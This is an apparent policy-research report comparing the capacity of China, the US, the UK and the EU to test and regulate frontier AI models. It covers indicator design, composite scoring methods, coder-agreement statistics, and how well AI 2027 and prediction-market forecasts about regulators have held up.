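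The network may matter less in future. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new China-led world AI organization would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety. Governments signed an agreement to found such an organization in Shanghai in July 2026. The network still held a closed-door discussion on testing and standards that month, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

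Several of its members do test models. Evaluations by CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have ranged from politically sensitive answers to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark in February 2026, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. CAICT has usually published results without naming the models, so outsiders can't check whether a developer fixed a problem.

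Other state bodies are building tests too. In July, an MIIT research centre began recruiting companies to help create a safety benchmark that will cover content, values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The national cyber emergency team announced its own AI testing initiative in May (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity*).

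The people who test models are gaining influence over standards. In March TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by the Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen. If the group adds tests for catastrophic abilities to the filing standard, China's existing check could become much more useful against these risks.

### China, the US, the UK and the EU side by side

The table compares the four governments' capacity to deal with frontier models in December 2026, using the latest public figures.

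| Part | China | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | No public total for frontier testing | At most about 43 in the US centre, plus other agencies | About 90 technical staff in the UK institute | 36 in the evaluation unit |
| Access before release | Compulsory for many public services; depth unknown | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary, from three leading developers | Can compel access; no compulsory test announced |
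| Visibility of training and internal use | Unknown | Tests of some unreleased models; California gets reports on internal risks | Depends on what companies share | Notice of large training runs; gaps for research |
| Legal powers | Can refuse a filing or stop a service | No general law, but export controls have blocked releases | No power over releases | Can order changes, withdraw models and impose fines |
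| Informal leverage | Party authority; few public records | Contracts and private requests | Goodwill, and American permission | Informal talks with companies that want to sell in Europe |

Information about China is missing in the areas that matter most to the comparison. A Chinese company could be giving the security services full access to its unreleased models without outsiders knowing. Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with developers as the US centre does, or that they can test models under classified conditions. That is useful evidence, but secrecy could also explain why no sign is visible.

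Published results are also an incomplete guide to how much safety testing Chinese companies do. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and just nine models had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested more models privately, and filing requires them to send officials some results that the public never sees.

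Testing is also weak outside China. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation.

### How far Beijing's reach extends

Those who think China has unusual reach can cite the fact that even Apple, one of the world's most valuable companies, has to file with regulators to offer its AI service there. Apple completed the filing for iPads and laptops in November 2026, according to headlines from 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China can also act on a large scale after products launch. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of content.

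Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the CAC, and Asia Society expects the regulator's warnings about AI to reach the leadership quickly. A Chinese developer would probably find it much harder to resist a party order than Anthropic did when it sued the US Defense Department.

The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024), a book on how China regulates its technology companies, that highly concentrated power can make enforcement uneven because agencies wait for signals from the top. They tend to be lenient while leaders want growth, crack down hard when leaders' priorities change, and ease off again when the economy suffers.

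Current signals in China favour growth. 周, 王 and 李 (2026) report in *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* that the government wants agents and smart devices to reach more than 90 per cent adoption by 2030. Local governments also have a reason to approve services. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) presents the city's number of AI model filings as an industrial success, although the city's cyberspace office is supposed to screen the applicants.

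Officials with limited expertise may depend on the companies they regulate. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the filing standard. They know the technology, but they also have an interest in a test their models can pass. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear whether officials can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition and how quickly companies release models.

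The response to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026, fits both accounts. MIIT issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February, the cyber emergency team followed in mid-March, and the Ministry of State Security published a safety manual a week later. The warnings reached audiences that few Western regulators could match. But the three bodies published their advice separately over six weeks, and Asia Society finds that no Chinese agency is clearly responsible for evaluating frontier risks.

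Beijing's reach is therefore well documented for products the public can see and content officials can recognise. The pre-launch check seems to have limits, since the 14,000 products far outnumber the 2,200 services and apps on the register. Some may not have needed to file, but others probably launched without doing so. For catastrophic risks, the public evidence supports those who doubt Beijing's capacity. A frightened leadership could make enforcement much stricter within weeks, but it couldn't train experienced testers that fast.

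### Coding China without assuming total control

Scenario writers sometimes confuse what Mann calls despotic power with what he calls infrastructural power when they assume that an authoritarian government must be a strong AI regulator because it can do whatever it likes to its companies.

Assuming that the Chinese government has total control can greatly distort a scenario exercise. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a Chinese developer trains a model that can break into well-defended networks. A scenario writer who assumes total control might give officials a 90 per cent chance of success at each of three steps: finding out about the model, recognising the danger, and stopping the company. The overall chance of success is then 0.9³, or 73 per cent. But party authority is direct evidence only about the last step. If the chance of finding out is 60 per cent and the chance of then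 recognising the danger is 30 per cent, the overall chance falls to 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 16 per cent.

A better coding scores content and catastrophic risk separately at each step. In the table below, 0 means no government body has the task or power, 1 means a body has it but no public evidence shows the government using it for this kind of risk, and 2 means such evidence exists. The table gives a range where secrecy could plausibly hide a higher score.

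| Step | China: content | China: catastrophic risk | US: catastrophic risk | UK: catastrophic risk | EU: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out | 2 | 1–2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Judging | 2 | 1–2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Changing | 2 | 1–2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

China gets at least a 1 for "judging" catastrophic risk because state-linked institutes run relevant tests, although it is unclear whether regulators act on them. The US gets a 2 for "changing" because it has blocked foreigners' access to a model over security fears. The EU gets a 1 for both because it has announced no compulsory evaluations or orders. The scores record whether a government has used a capacity at all, so two governments with a 2 may differ greatly in skill.

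Organizers could run an exercise with a Chinese government team twice, once with the low end of each range and once with the high end. If the Chinese team contains the dangerous model only in the high version, the result depends on something that nobody outside China's government currently knows, and the organizers should report that. A documented case would narrow the range, such as the CAC delaying a leading developer's launch because a state laboratory had found that the model could help make a biological weapon.

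## Which indicators track real ability, and how to combine them

In the comparison of China with Western governments, a score of 2 means only that a government has used a capacity at least once. To tell a good regulator from a poor one, an exercise needs indicators that rise as a regulator gets better at its work, and a rule for what to do when those indicators conflict.

### From money to safer models

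Suppose a safety institute receives £60 million for the year. Its staff test 12 new models before release. They find that a simple trick gets one of the models to help with a cyberattack and tell the developer, which fixes the flaw before launch. An indicator can measure any of these four stages: the funding, the testing, the discovery of the flaw, or the fix.

| Stage | Example of an indicator | How it can mislead |
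|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Annual budget for testing | The institute may not spend the money, or may spend it badly |
| Activities | Models tested before release | Staff can raise the number by running short, easy tests |
| Outputs | Serious flaws reported to developers | A low number may mean safe models or weak testers |
| Effects | Share of those flaws that developers fix before release | Developers might have fixed them anyway |

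Input indicators measure the first stage. Output indicators measure what a regulator does or changes, so they cover the other three. The later stages matter more to a scenario, but they are harder to observe and depend more on the companies.

Legal powers are also an input, and evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that they are little guide to ability on their own. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a study of misinformation laws around the world, compared an index of governments' formal powers with a measure of government effectiveness and found almost no correlation (about −0.03). The index had a correlation of −0.26 with the rule of law, perhaps because some governments that take wide powers over speech face few legal limits. Neither figure measures how well governments enforce misinformation laws, and frontier AI may be different.

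Counting activities can overstate a government's progress when it has done only the easiest part. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) explains why AI governance in North Carolina made systems visible before giving people a way to challenge them. An existing office can compile an inventory of AI systems as part of its normal reporting, but a complaints process with real authority needs new staff and legal standing. The inventory would raise the activity count, even though nobody could yet get a harmful decision corrected.

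Outputs are hard to interpret without data on the activities behind them. A regulator that issues no orders may be effective or idle, and the number of models it has tested helps show which. A rise in outputs can also be ambiguous. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* reports that South Korean police caught more offenders under the country's misinformation laws in 2024, the year they set up a dedicated task force. At least part of the increase may reflect more investigators rather than more offences.

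Preparedness scores can also fail to predict results in a crisis. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) describes a reassessment of the Global Health Security Index, which had scored countries' readiness for epidemics before COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person, though this later reversed. The reassessment concluded that how well a preparedness score predicts results depends on what governments go on to do. A scenario writer should therefore expect a better response from a government with a high AI readiness score, but still allow for the possibility that it fails.

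### The World Internet Conference's assessment

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference published the most detailed recent attempt to measure readiness for frontier AI. It assessed 24 countries on six dimensions, divided into 22 indicators. The indicators are based on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a law requires companies to report AI incidents. The answers place each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, S (highest), A, B, C or D. The conference treats S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements".

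| Dimension | Assessments in the top two tiers | Weakest indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organization | 51% | Resources and implementation (7 countries) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border information and exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident reporting (6) |
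| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Scores for institutions varied widely around the average of 51 per cent. Sixteen countries reached the top two tiers for setting technical standards, but only seven did for resources and implementation. Governments seem to find it easier to write rules than to staff and fund the bodies that apply them.

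To reach a higher tier, a country must meet additional requirements. For incident reporting, a country gets an A if it has an official channel for reports, a legal duty to use it, and a public record of officials receiving or handling an actual AI incident since 2024. A country with the channel and the duty but no such record gets a B. This is a good rule because a law that has never produced a report can't earn a top score. The rule for deployment controls is similarly strict, requiring that an authority has begun to suspend, withdraw or restrict an AI system. Only five countries passed.

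The rule for resources is much weaker. A country can get an A with a permanent body for AI governance, binding rules for officials' own use of AI, and either a training programme for civil servants or a published budget of any size. It doesn't need anyone who can test a frontier model. Some of the seven countries in the top tiers may therefore be able to do very little about a dangerous model.

Companies' work can also raise a country's tier. For adversarial testing, the assessment counts results published by any domestic institution, including AI companies. The United States could therefore score well because OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own tests, even if the US centre published nothing. That is reasonable when measuring a whole country's readiness, but designers of a scenario about regulatory capacity need to know what the government can do when it doubts a company's tests.

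Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the project. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference, which published the work in Beijing. Employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax contributed, and China, one of the countries assessed, regulates all five companies. These ties don't make the results wrong. The assessment gives no country an overall score or rank, which leaves less room for favouritism, and its detailed rules let another team repeat the work.

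Public evidence has limits that no team can remove. A "no" in the assessment means that researchers found no evidence in the listed sources, so a secretive government may look less ready than it is. For example, researchers could not have counted the National Security Agency's private request to pause cryptography research until the press reported it. The evidence also stops at 31 August 2026, a week after the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that the OECD has similar trouble with its own AI index because comparable data are scarce and policies change quickly.

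### Scoring what policy texts provide for

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring policy documents on 25 criteria, including human oversight, enforceability and institutional capacity. Evaluators first set a cutoff date and list every official document in force or adopted by then. They score each part of a criterion from 1 (no provision) to 5 (a detailed provision with a responsible body) and cite the text that supports the score. Evaluators then average the scores, giving equal weight to each of five categories.

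In the published example, which scores legal force, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5 because they are binding laws. Singapore's framework for AI governance would get a 2 because it is detailed but voluntary. Prabhakar and colleagues stress that such scores don't measure enforcement or results, and they have not yet applied the full framework to any country.

Their framework and the conference's assessment therefore measure different things. The framework gives South Korea full marks for legal force despite its small fines, but under the conference's rules the country would also need a record of action to reach the top tier on several indicators. A scenario writer could start with the framework to find out what officials are allowed to do in 2027. The conference's records are more useful for checking whether officials have done anything similar before.

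The two methods also treat missing evidence differently. Suppose a criterion has three equally weighted parts. A government scores 4 on two of them, but evaluators can't find a reliable translation of the document that covers the third. Under the conference's approach, they would assume there is no provision and score that part 1, which gives an average of (4 + 4 + 1) / 3 = 3. Prabhakar and colleagues would mark the part "not scorable" and leave it out, which gives an average of 4, and would report how much of the criterion they had scored. A government that keeps documents secret can therefore get a lower score under the conference's approach and a higher one when missing parts are left out. Publishing both averages would show how much the score depends on the missing document.

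### What Basel II shows about compliance

A regulator can record perfect compliance and still not know whether companies are safe. Engin and colleagues give the example of Basel II, international banking rules from the 2000s that let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital to hold against losses.

In simplified form, a bank had to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of its loans after weighting them for risk. If its model weighted £100 million of loans at 50 per cent, the bank needed £4 million, but if the model weighted them at 25 per cent, it needed only £2 million. The bank complied with the rule either way. To tell whether £2 million was too little, a supervisor had to judge the model, and Engin and colleagues report that regulators systematically lacked the technical capacity to do so. The consequences became visible in the 2008 financial crisis, but the crisis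 had many other causes, so we can't tell from it how much harm this gap did.

Suppose the law requires AI developers to report whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Every developer files a complete report on time and concludes that its model is safe. The compliance rate is 100 per cent, whether the conclusions are right or wrong. A more useful indicator is the share of these conclusions that the regulator has checked with its own tests.

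### Putting scores on one scale

Staff, days and legal powers are measured in different units, so anyone combining them must first convert them to a common scale. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes several ways to do this, and the choice can greatly affect the results when only a few governments are compared.

One method gives the lowest value 0 and the highest 1, and spaces the rest proportionally between them. The latest public staff figures are 90 for the UK institute, at most about 43 for the US centre and 36 for the EU's evaluation unit. On this scale the UK gets 1, the US gets (43 − 36) / (90 − 36) = 0.13, and the EU gets 0. The EU's zero is misleading because its unit has 36 employees, and its score would rise if the exercise added a country with fewer staff.

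It is better to divide headcount by a target, because adding or removing a country then doesn't affect the others' scores. IFP estimated that the US centre would need about 150 people to do its full list of tasks. Against that target, the UK scores 0.60, the US 0.29 and the EU 0.24.

The OECD also advises adjusting indicators for a country's size, using a measure such as population or national income. For a body that tests frontier models, adjusting for the number of developers or major releases is more suitable.

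### Two states that change places

Suppose an exercise scores two invented states from 0 to 1 on legal powers, staff, access to models and visibility. State A has strong laws but few experts. State B has excellent testers and good relations with developers, but almost no legal powers.

| | Powers | Staff | Access | Visibility | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
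| State A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | **0.51** | **0.3** |
| State B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | **0.575** | 0.44 | 0.1 |

The arithmetic mean adds the four scores and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root:

$$G = \sqrt[4]{x_1 \times x_2 \times x_3 \times x_4}$$

The minimum is just the lowest score. B leads on the arithmetic mean, and A leads on the other two.

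The rules give different results because they differ in how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The arithmetic mean allows full substitution, so a gain of 0.1 in staff cancels a loss of 0.1 in powers, however weak the powers already are. The geometric mean allows proportional substitution, so doubling one score cancels halving another, and a loss of a given size lowers the result more where a state is already weak. The minimum allows no substitution. Mazziota and Pareto (2022) call the arithmetic mean compensatory, and the other two partially compensatory or non-compensatory.

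The assumptions also lead to different advice. If State B can raise one score by 0.1, its arithmetic mean rises to 0.6 whether it chooses powers or staff. Stronger powers would raise B's geometric mean from 0.44 to 0.53, ahead of A's, while better staff would raise it only to 0.46 and would leave B's minimum score unchanged.

A single zero makes a geometric mean zero. The UK had no power over model releases in December 2026, so an unadjusted geometric mean would give it a capacity score of zero, even though its testers had learned a great deal about OpenAI's models. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, met this problem when they tested the stability of their ranking of 135 countries. They added 50 to each score out of 100 before taking the geometric mean, then subtracted 50 from the result. Applied to the two invented states, this adjustment shrinks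 A's lead from 0.07 to about 0.001. An adjustment for zeros can therefore matter as much as the choice of mean.

Adeleke and colleagues use arithmetic averages for their published scores. Switching to geometric averages changed the ranking more than any other modelling choice they tested, mainly because many countries had zeros or very uneven scores. Even under a set of simpler models with different weights and scales, China's rank of 42nd could fall to 72nd, while the UK stayed between 6th and 11th. The index covers human rights, labour and many other aspects of responsible AI, so these ranks don't measure the ability to regulate frontier developers. But the shifts in rank show why an exercise shouldn't rely on small differences in a combined score.

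### Choosing a rule for a scenario

The best rule for combining scores depends on how the capacities work together in the scenario. Some capacities are alternatives, so any one of them is enough. For example, officials may learn about a dangerous model from their own tests, a company's report or a whistleblower. If these routes are independent and have chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.76. Averaging the three chances would give 0.37, less than half the correct figure.

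Multiplying the numbers for the successive steps of finding out, judging and changing works well if they are probabilities, as in the halt order example. It works less well for ordinary scores, because a staff score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance of anything. Prabhakar and colleagues make a similar point about their five levels, which are in order but not necessarily evenly spaced.

Whether a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another also depends on the company. State B's weak powers hardly matter if a developer cooperates, but they matter a great deal if it refuses to share its model. Exercise designers should therefore keep the scores separate and use those that bear on the event being played. If they must publish one number, they should print the lowest of the separate scores beside it and check whether the countries rank in the same order under all three rules.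 States A and B don't, so the designers shouldn't call either the stronger regulator.

### A short set of indicators

Six indicators, two for each step, would cover most of what a scenario needs. Staff time is the only input among them.

| Step | Indicator | Evidence for including it | What is only a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Share of new flagship models that officials test before release | The UK institute lost access in September 2026 with its staff and budget unchanged | Which developers to list |
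| Finding out | Notification delay, counted from the incident | Australia waited 83 days to hear about the Medicare breach | How long is too long |
| Judging | Staff-years of testing per major release | Headcount alone can mislead, as with police numbers and state capacity | How much time is enough |
| Judging | Share of developers' main safety claims that officials have checked with their own tests | Bank supervisors under Basel II couldn't check the models they relied on | Which claims to count |
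| Changing | Share of formal demands and orders that developers obey, including any they first resisted | Formal powers over misinformation barely correlate with government effectiveness | How to score a regulator that has made no demands |
| Changing | Share of serious flaws reported by officials that developers fix before release | It measures a change in the product, though no study yet links it to fewer accidents | Whether developers would have fixed the flaws anyway |

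The evidence is better for some of these indicators than for others. The case for measuring access separately comes directly from frontier AI. The evidence for checking claims and for looking beyond formal powers comes from banking and misinformation, and might not carry over fully. The case for measuring the share of serious flaws that get fixed rests mostly on reasoning. Developers rarely publish enough to calculate this share, and they could raise it by disputing which flaws are serious. Testers should therefore rate each flaw's severity before reporting it, and retest the model after the fix.

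Legal powers should appear alongside the six indicators as a list, with dates, of what officials may do. They shouldn't be included in an average, because a high score for a strong law could hide the fact that no one is able to apply it.

Equal weights would also be a judgement. Adeleke and colleagues gave government policy 60 per cent of their index, partly because team members had divided 100 points among its parts in an earlier exercise. A scenario team could do the same, as long as it settles the weights before seeing which country benefits. For most exercises it would be simpler to leave the six numbers separate, give a range wherever the evidence is secret, and test them against what governments did between 2023 and 2026.

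## Checking scenario values against what governments built from 2023 to 2026

The starting values of a scenario set in 2028 are mostly claims about what governments have today, so anyone can check them against public records. Those records also show how quickly governments have gained and lost regulatory capacity, which helps readers judge whether later parts of the scenario are plausible.

### A procedure another team could repeat

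1. **Write the value as a dated statement with a threshold.** An example is "on 31 August 2025, the UK institute had at least 80 technical staff". If a statement contains two events, split it.
2. **Collect public evidence from before that date.** Start with official documents, then use the press, and save copies because web pages change.
3. **Have two people code the value separately.** Neither should know the scenario's value or the other person's choice.
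4. **Measure their agreement before they discuss it.** A third person can then settle the remaining differences.
5. **Compare the result with the scenario.** Mark each scenario value as true, false, unclear or not yet due.

Some questions stay unclear even after their date has passed. Sempere (2023), in *AI safety forecasting questions*, marked which questions suited a forecasting tournament and which needed longer research first. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027, usefully states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

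### Three governments at four dates

The coding below uses these illustrative thresholds. Anything less than medium is low.

| Part | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 25 technical staff or $20 million a year | 80 technical staff or $67 million a year |
| Access | In the past 12 months, a developer gave officials a new flagship model before release | Level 4 or 5 on the five-level access scale |
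| Visibility | The law requires reports on large training runs, internal use or incidents | The law requires all three, and officials hear of nine in ten known incidents before the public does |
| Powers | Officials can fine a frontier developer, or restrict a model in some cases | Officials can order a model off their market |

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives a range starting at $67 million for the cost of running an adequate American centre.

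In the next table, L, M and H stand for low, medium and high. A question mark means a careful coder could choose a neighbouring value. Each date is the last day of its month, except 5 December 2026. The values come from a single coding, so a second person should repeat the coding before anyone relies on them.

| Government | Part | Nov 2023 | Aug 2024 | Aug 2025 | Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
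| US | Staff | L | L | L | L? |
| US | Access | L | L? | M | M |
| US | Visibility | M? | M | L | M? |
| US | Powers | L | L | L | M? |
| UK | Staff | M? | M | H | H |
| UK | Access | L | M | M | M |
| UK | Visibility | L | L | L | L |
| UK | Powers | L | L | L | L |
| EU | Staff | L | M? | M | M |
| EU | Access | L | L | L | L |
| EU | Visibility | L | L | M | M |
| EU | Powers | L | L | L | H |

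Five of the seven question marks are in the American rows. In November 2023, President Biden's reporting order was a month old, and companies may not have filed anything yet. In August 2024, the US centre had just signed its first testing agreements, but its first joint tests with the UK came later that year. A coder who counts agreements would give the centre an M.

The American values for December 2026 depend partly on whether California counts. Without California's law, which requires reports and allows fines, visibility would drop to L. Powers would probably stay at M, because federal officials have used export law to keep a model from foreigners. If press reports that these officials have privately rejected several models are right, an H for powers might be fairer. The L for staff is also doubtful, because the centre could afford at most about 43 people, and 25 of them might be technical.

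The UK's first M for staff is based on an announcement of £100 million, about $125 million at the time. The M is correct if the government meant to spend the money over six years or less. The EU's M in August 2024 is even closer to the threshold of 25, since the AI Office had recruited 27 technology specialists. CFG found that the office still had no head of its AI safety unit more than 100 days after its launch.

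The EU scores M for visibility and L for powers in August 2025. Companies' reporting duties began to apply that month, as Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) explains, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. The EU's access score is still L in December 2026 because no developer is publicly known to have given it an unreleased model. The right to demand a model doesn't count toward access because it is already counted under powers.

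### Measuring whether two coders agree

Two coders can agree often just because most values are low. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of values on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The table has 29 Ls, 16 Ms and 3 Hs. If two coders used the letters in those proportions but placed them at random, they would agree on (29/48)² + (16/48)² + (3/48)² = 48 per cent of the values. If they agree on 40 of the 48, or 83 per cent, kappa is (0.83 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.68.

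Before coding, the team should decide the lowest kappa it will accept, and it should calculate kappa separately for each part. If the coders agree about staff but not about powers, the definition of powers probably needs rewriting. Weighted kappa treats a disagreement between L and H as worse than one between L and M. Neither version detects a mistake that both coders make, for example because they relied on the same wrong article.

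### How capacity has grown and fallen

The four parts have not increased together in any of the three governments. The UK gained staff and access but no reporting duties or powers. The EU gained staff first, then visibility, then powers. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the US gained access to models but lost its reporting duty, a change that a single variable running from "weak" to "strong" could not describe.

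Each row allows three comparisons between consecutive dates, or 36 in all. The value rose in eight, stayed the same in 27 and fell in one. A value that is already low can't fall, so a fall was possible in only 11 comparisons. Changing any doubtful value to its neighbour would not add or remove a fall.

The table also misses the UK's loss of access in September 2026, because the UK had recovered it by December. The 11 comparisons follow values at medium or high for about 12 years in total, so two falls amount to roughly one per value every six years. In December 2026 the three governments had eight values at medium or high. If each has a one in six chance of falling during 2027, independently of the others, the chance that at least one falls is 1 − (5/6)⁸, or 77 per cent. Two falls are too few for a reliable rate, and the true rate could easily be half or double, but a scenario in which no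 value ever falls still needs a justification.

Governments have taken very different lengths of time to gain and start using new powers. The EU approved the AI Act on 21 May 2024, and the Commission gained its main powers over models 803 days later. It sent its first formal requests 22 days after that, or 27 if Forkast is right about the date, so the law's own timetable accounted for nearly all of the wait. New York's law took effect about a year after it was signed, and California's after about three months. China's regulator was filing generative AI services within four months of its rules taking effect.

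A government can get AI developers to cooperate sooner than it can pass a law. By May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, the UK AI Security Institute had reported testing a frontier model before release. A government can remove capacity even faster. The US reporting requirement, which had lasted about 15 months, ended in a single day.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), is a good scenario to check because it aims for predictive accuracy and invites readers to judge it later. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and makes several specific claims about governments.

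In the scenario, OpenBrain shows a new model to the "U.S. AI Safety Institute" in February 2027. The real institute changed its name in June 2025, two months after the scenario came out. A strict coder would mark the name as false, while one who accepts successor bodies would mark the event as not yet due.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has promised to give the UK institute its models before deployment, but the promise covers only public releases, so British officials don't know about the models kept inside the company. The UK's real position in December 2026 is similar. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not anticipate that the US government would interrupt even the pre-deployment tests of public releases.

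In the scenario, the Defense Department expands its direct contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, though bureaucracy slows the expansion. The department actually signed large contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, more than a year earlier, and a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's model turned out to be a bigger obstacle than bureaucracy. By early 2027 in the scenario, the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop" OpenBrain. This fits the federal government's recent behaviour, but the European Commission can now also keep a model off the European market.

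Two other assessments grade the scenario more broadly. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. It covered capabilities, revenue and computing, but not regulators. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions and found that those about safety, security and governance were tending to come true early. It rated 27 of the 53 (51 per cent) as confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the 22 that were still emerging or untestable raises the share to 27 of 31 (87 per cent). AI agents gather the tracker's evidence and one person approves each change, so nobody can calculate a kappa for it.

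Hindsight can make a loose match look exact. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares the government's exclusion of Anthropic with a passage in which OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety. Both involve safety and politics, but a coder who had recorded the statement in 2025 would have looked for dismissals inside a company. FutureSearch also places the passage on defence contracts in early 2026, although the scenario sets it in late 2026. The update acknowledges that a story is hard to score for accuracy.

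### Scoring public forecasts

Probabilities are easier to score than stories. The Brier score measures how far they were from what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

*N* is the number of forecasts, and $f_i$ is the probability given to event *i*. The outcome $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1.

In March 2024 President Biden asked Congress for $50 million for the US centre, which had received $10 million, according to Manifold's *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase* (2024). Suppose a forecaster had given a 70 per cent chance that the centre's budget would pass $50 million. It didn't, so the forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a 50 per cent forecast always scores 0.25. If the budget had passed $50 million, the 70 per cent forecast would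 have scored 0.09. Over many such forecasts, saying 70 per cent beats saying 50 per cent only if the events happen more than 60 per cent of the time.

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money, gave the centre a 26 per cent chance of a larger appropriation for 2026. They put the chance of a yes at 21 per cent on the question *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models before 2026?*

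Another Manifold question asked whether the government would announce the US AI Safety Institute's closure in 2025 if Trump won the election. The probability stood at 48 per cent in one snapshot. In February 2025 Fortune (2025) called the institute "effectively done for", after reports that its parent agency might lose up to 500 staff. The government renamed it instead, and a moderator decided that this wasn't a closure. One trader objected that the new body might no longer be about safety. Another had asked earlier how a renaming would count, but the rules didn't cover that case.

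A fourth market, Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*, covered action against a frontier developer in 2026 and stood at 63 per cent that spring. Its rules count a publicly announced formal request for information as enforcement action, so the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic should be enough to resolve the market to Yes.

The last forecast comes from a 2023 workshop that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held with the Future of Life Institute. Participants turned four scenarios for 2030 into indicators, and then turned the indicators into forecasting questions. An average of five or six people answered each question, and they gave a 15 per cent chance that by 2026 the US would require companies to report large training runs.

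| Event | Forecast | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US requires reports of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Ordered in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 0.72 |
| Larger appropriation for the US centre in 2026 | 26% | Apparently no increase | 0.07 |
| Shutdown of the US centre announced in 2025 | 48% | No | 0.23 |
| US or California requires training licences before 2026 | 21% | No | 0.04 |
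| EU enforcement action against a frontier developer in 2026 | 63% | Yes, under the market's rules | 0.14 |

The average is 0.24, hardly better than forecasting 50 per cent every time. But it depends heavily on how the first question is worded. If that question is whether the duty was still in force at the start of 2026, the answer is no, so its score falls to 0.02 and the average to 0.10. Anyone writing a question about a regulator should therefore specify whether a power only has to exist at some point or must last until a certain date. The snapshots also come from different times before the outcomes, so the average is weak evidence of the forecasters' skill.

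Easy questions can make a forecasting record look much better. Metaculus forecasters' final estimate for *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (Beck, Aldred and Morrison, 2023) was 99 per cent, and the answer was yes. *Forecasted Questions* (RAND Forecasting Initiative) showed a 1 per cent chance of substantive federal AI legislation in 2025 with 26 days of the year left, and no general AI law passed. Adding these two forecasts would improve the average from 0.24 to 0.17, although both answers were nearly certain by then. Similarly, the final Metaculus forecast for *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (Schoenegger, 2021) was only nine days out, but forecasters could update it until the Act passed.

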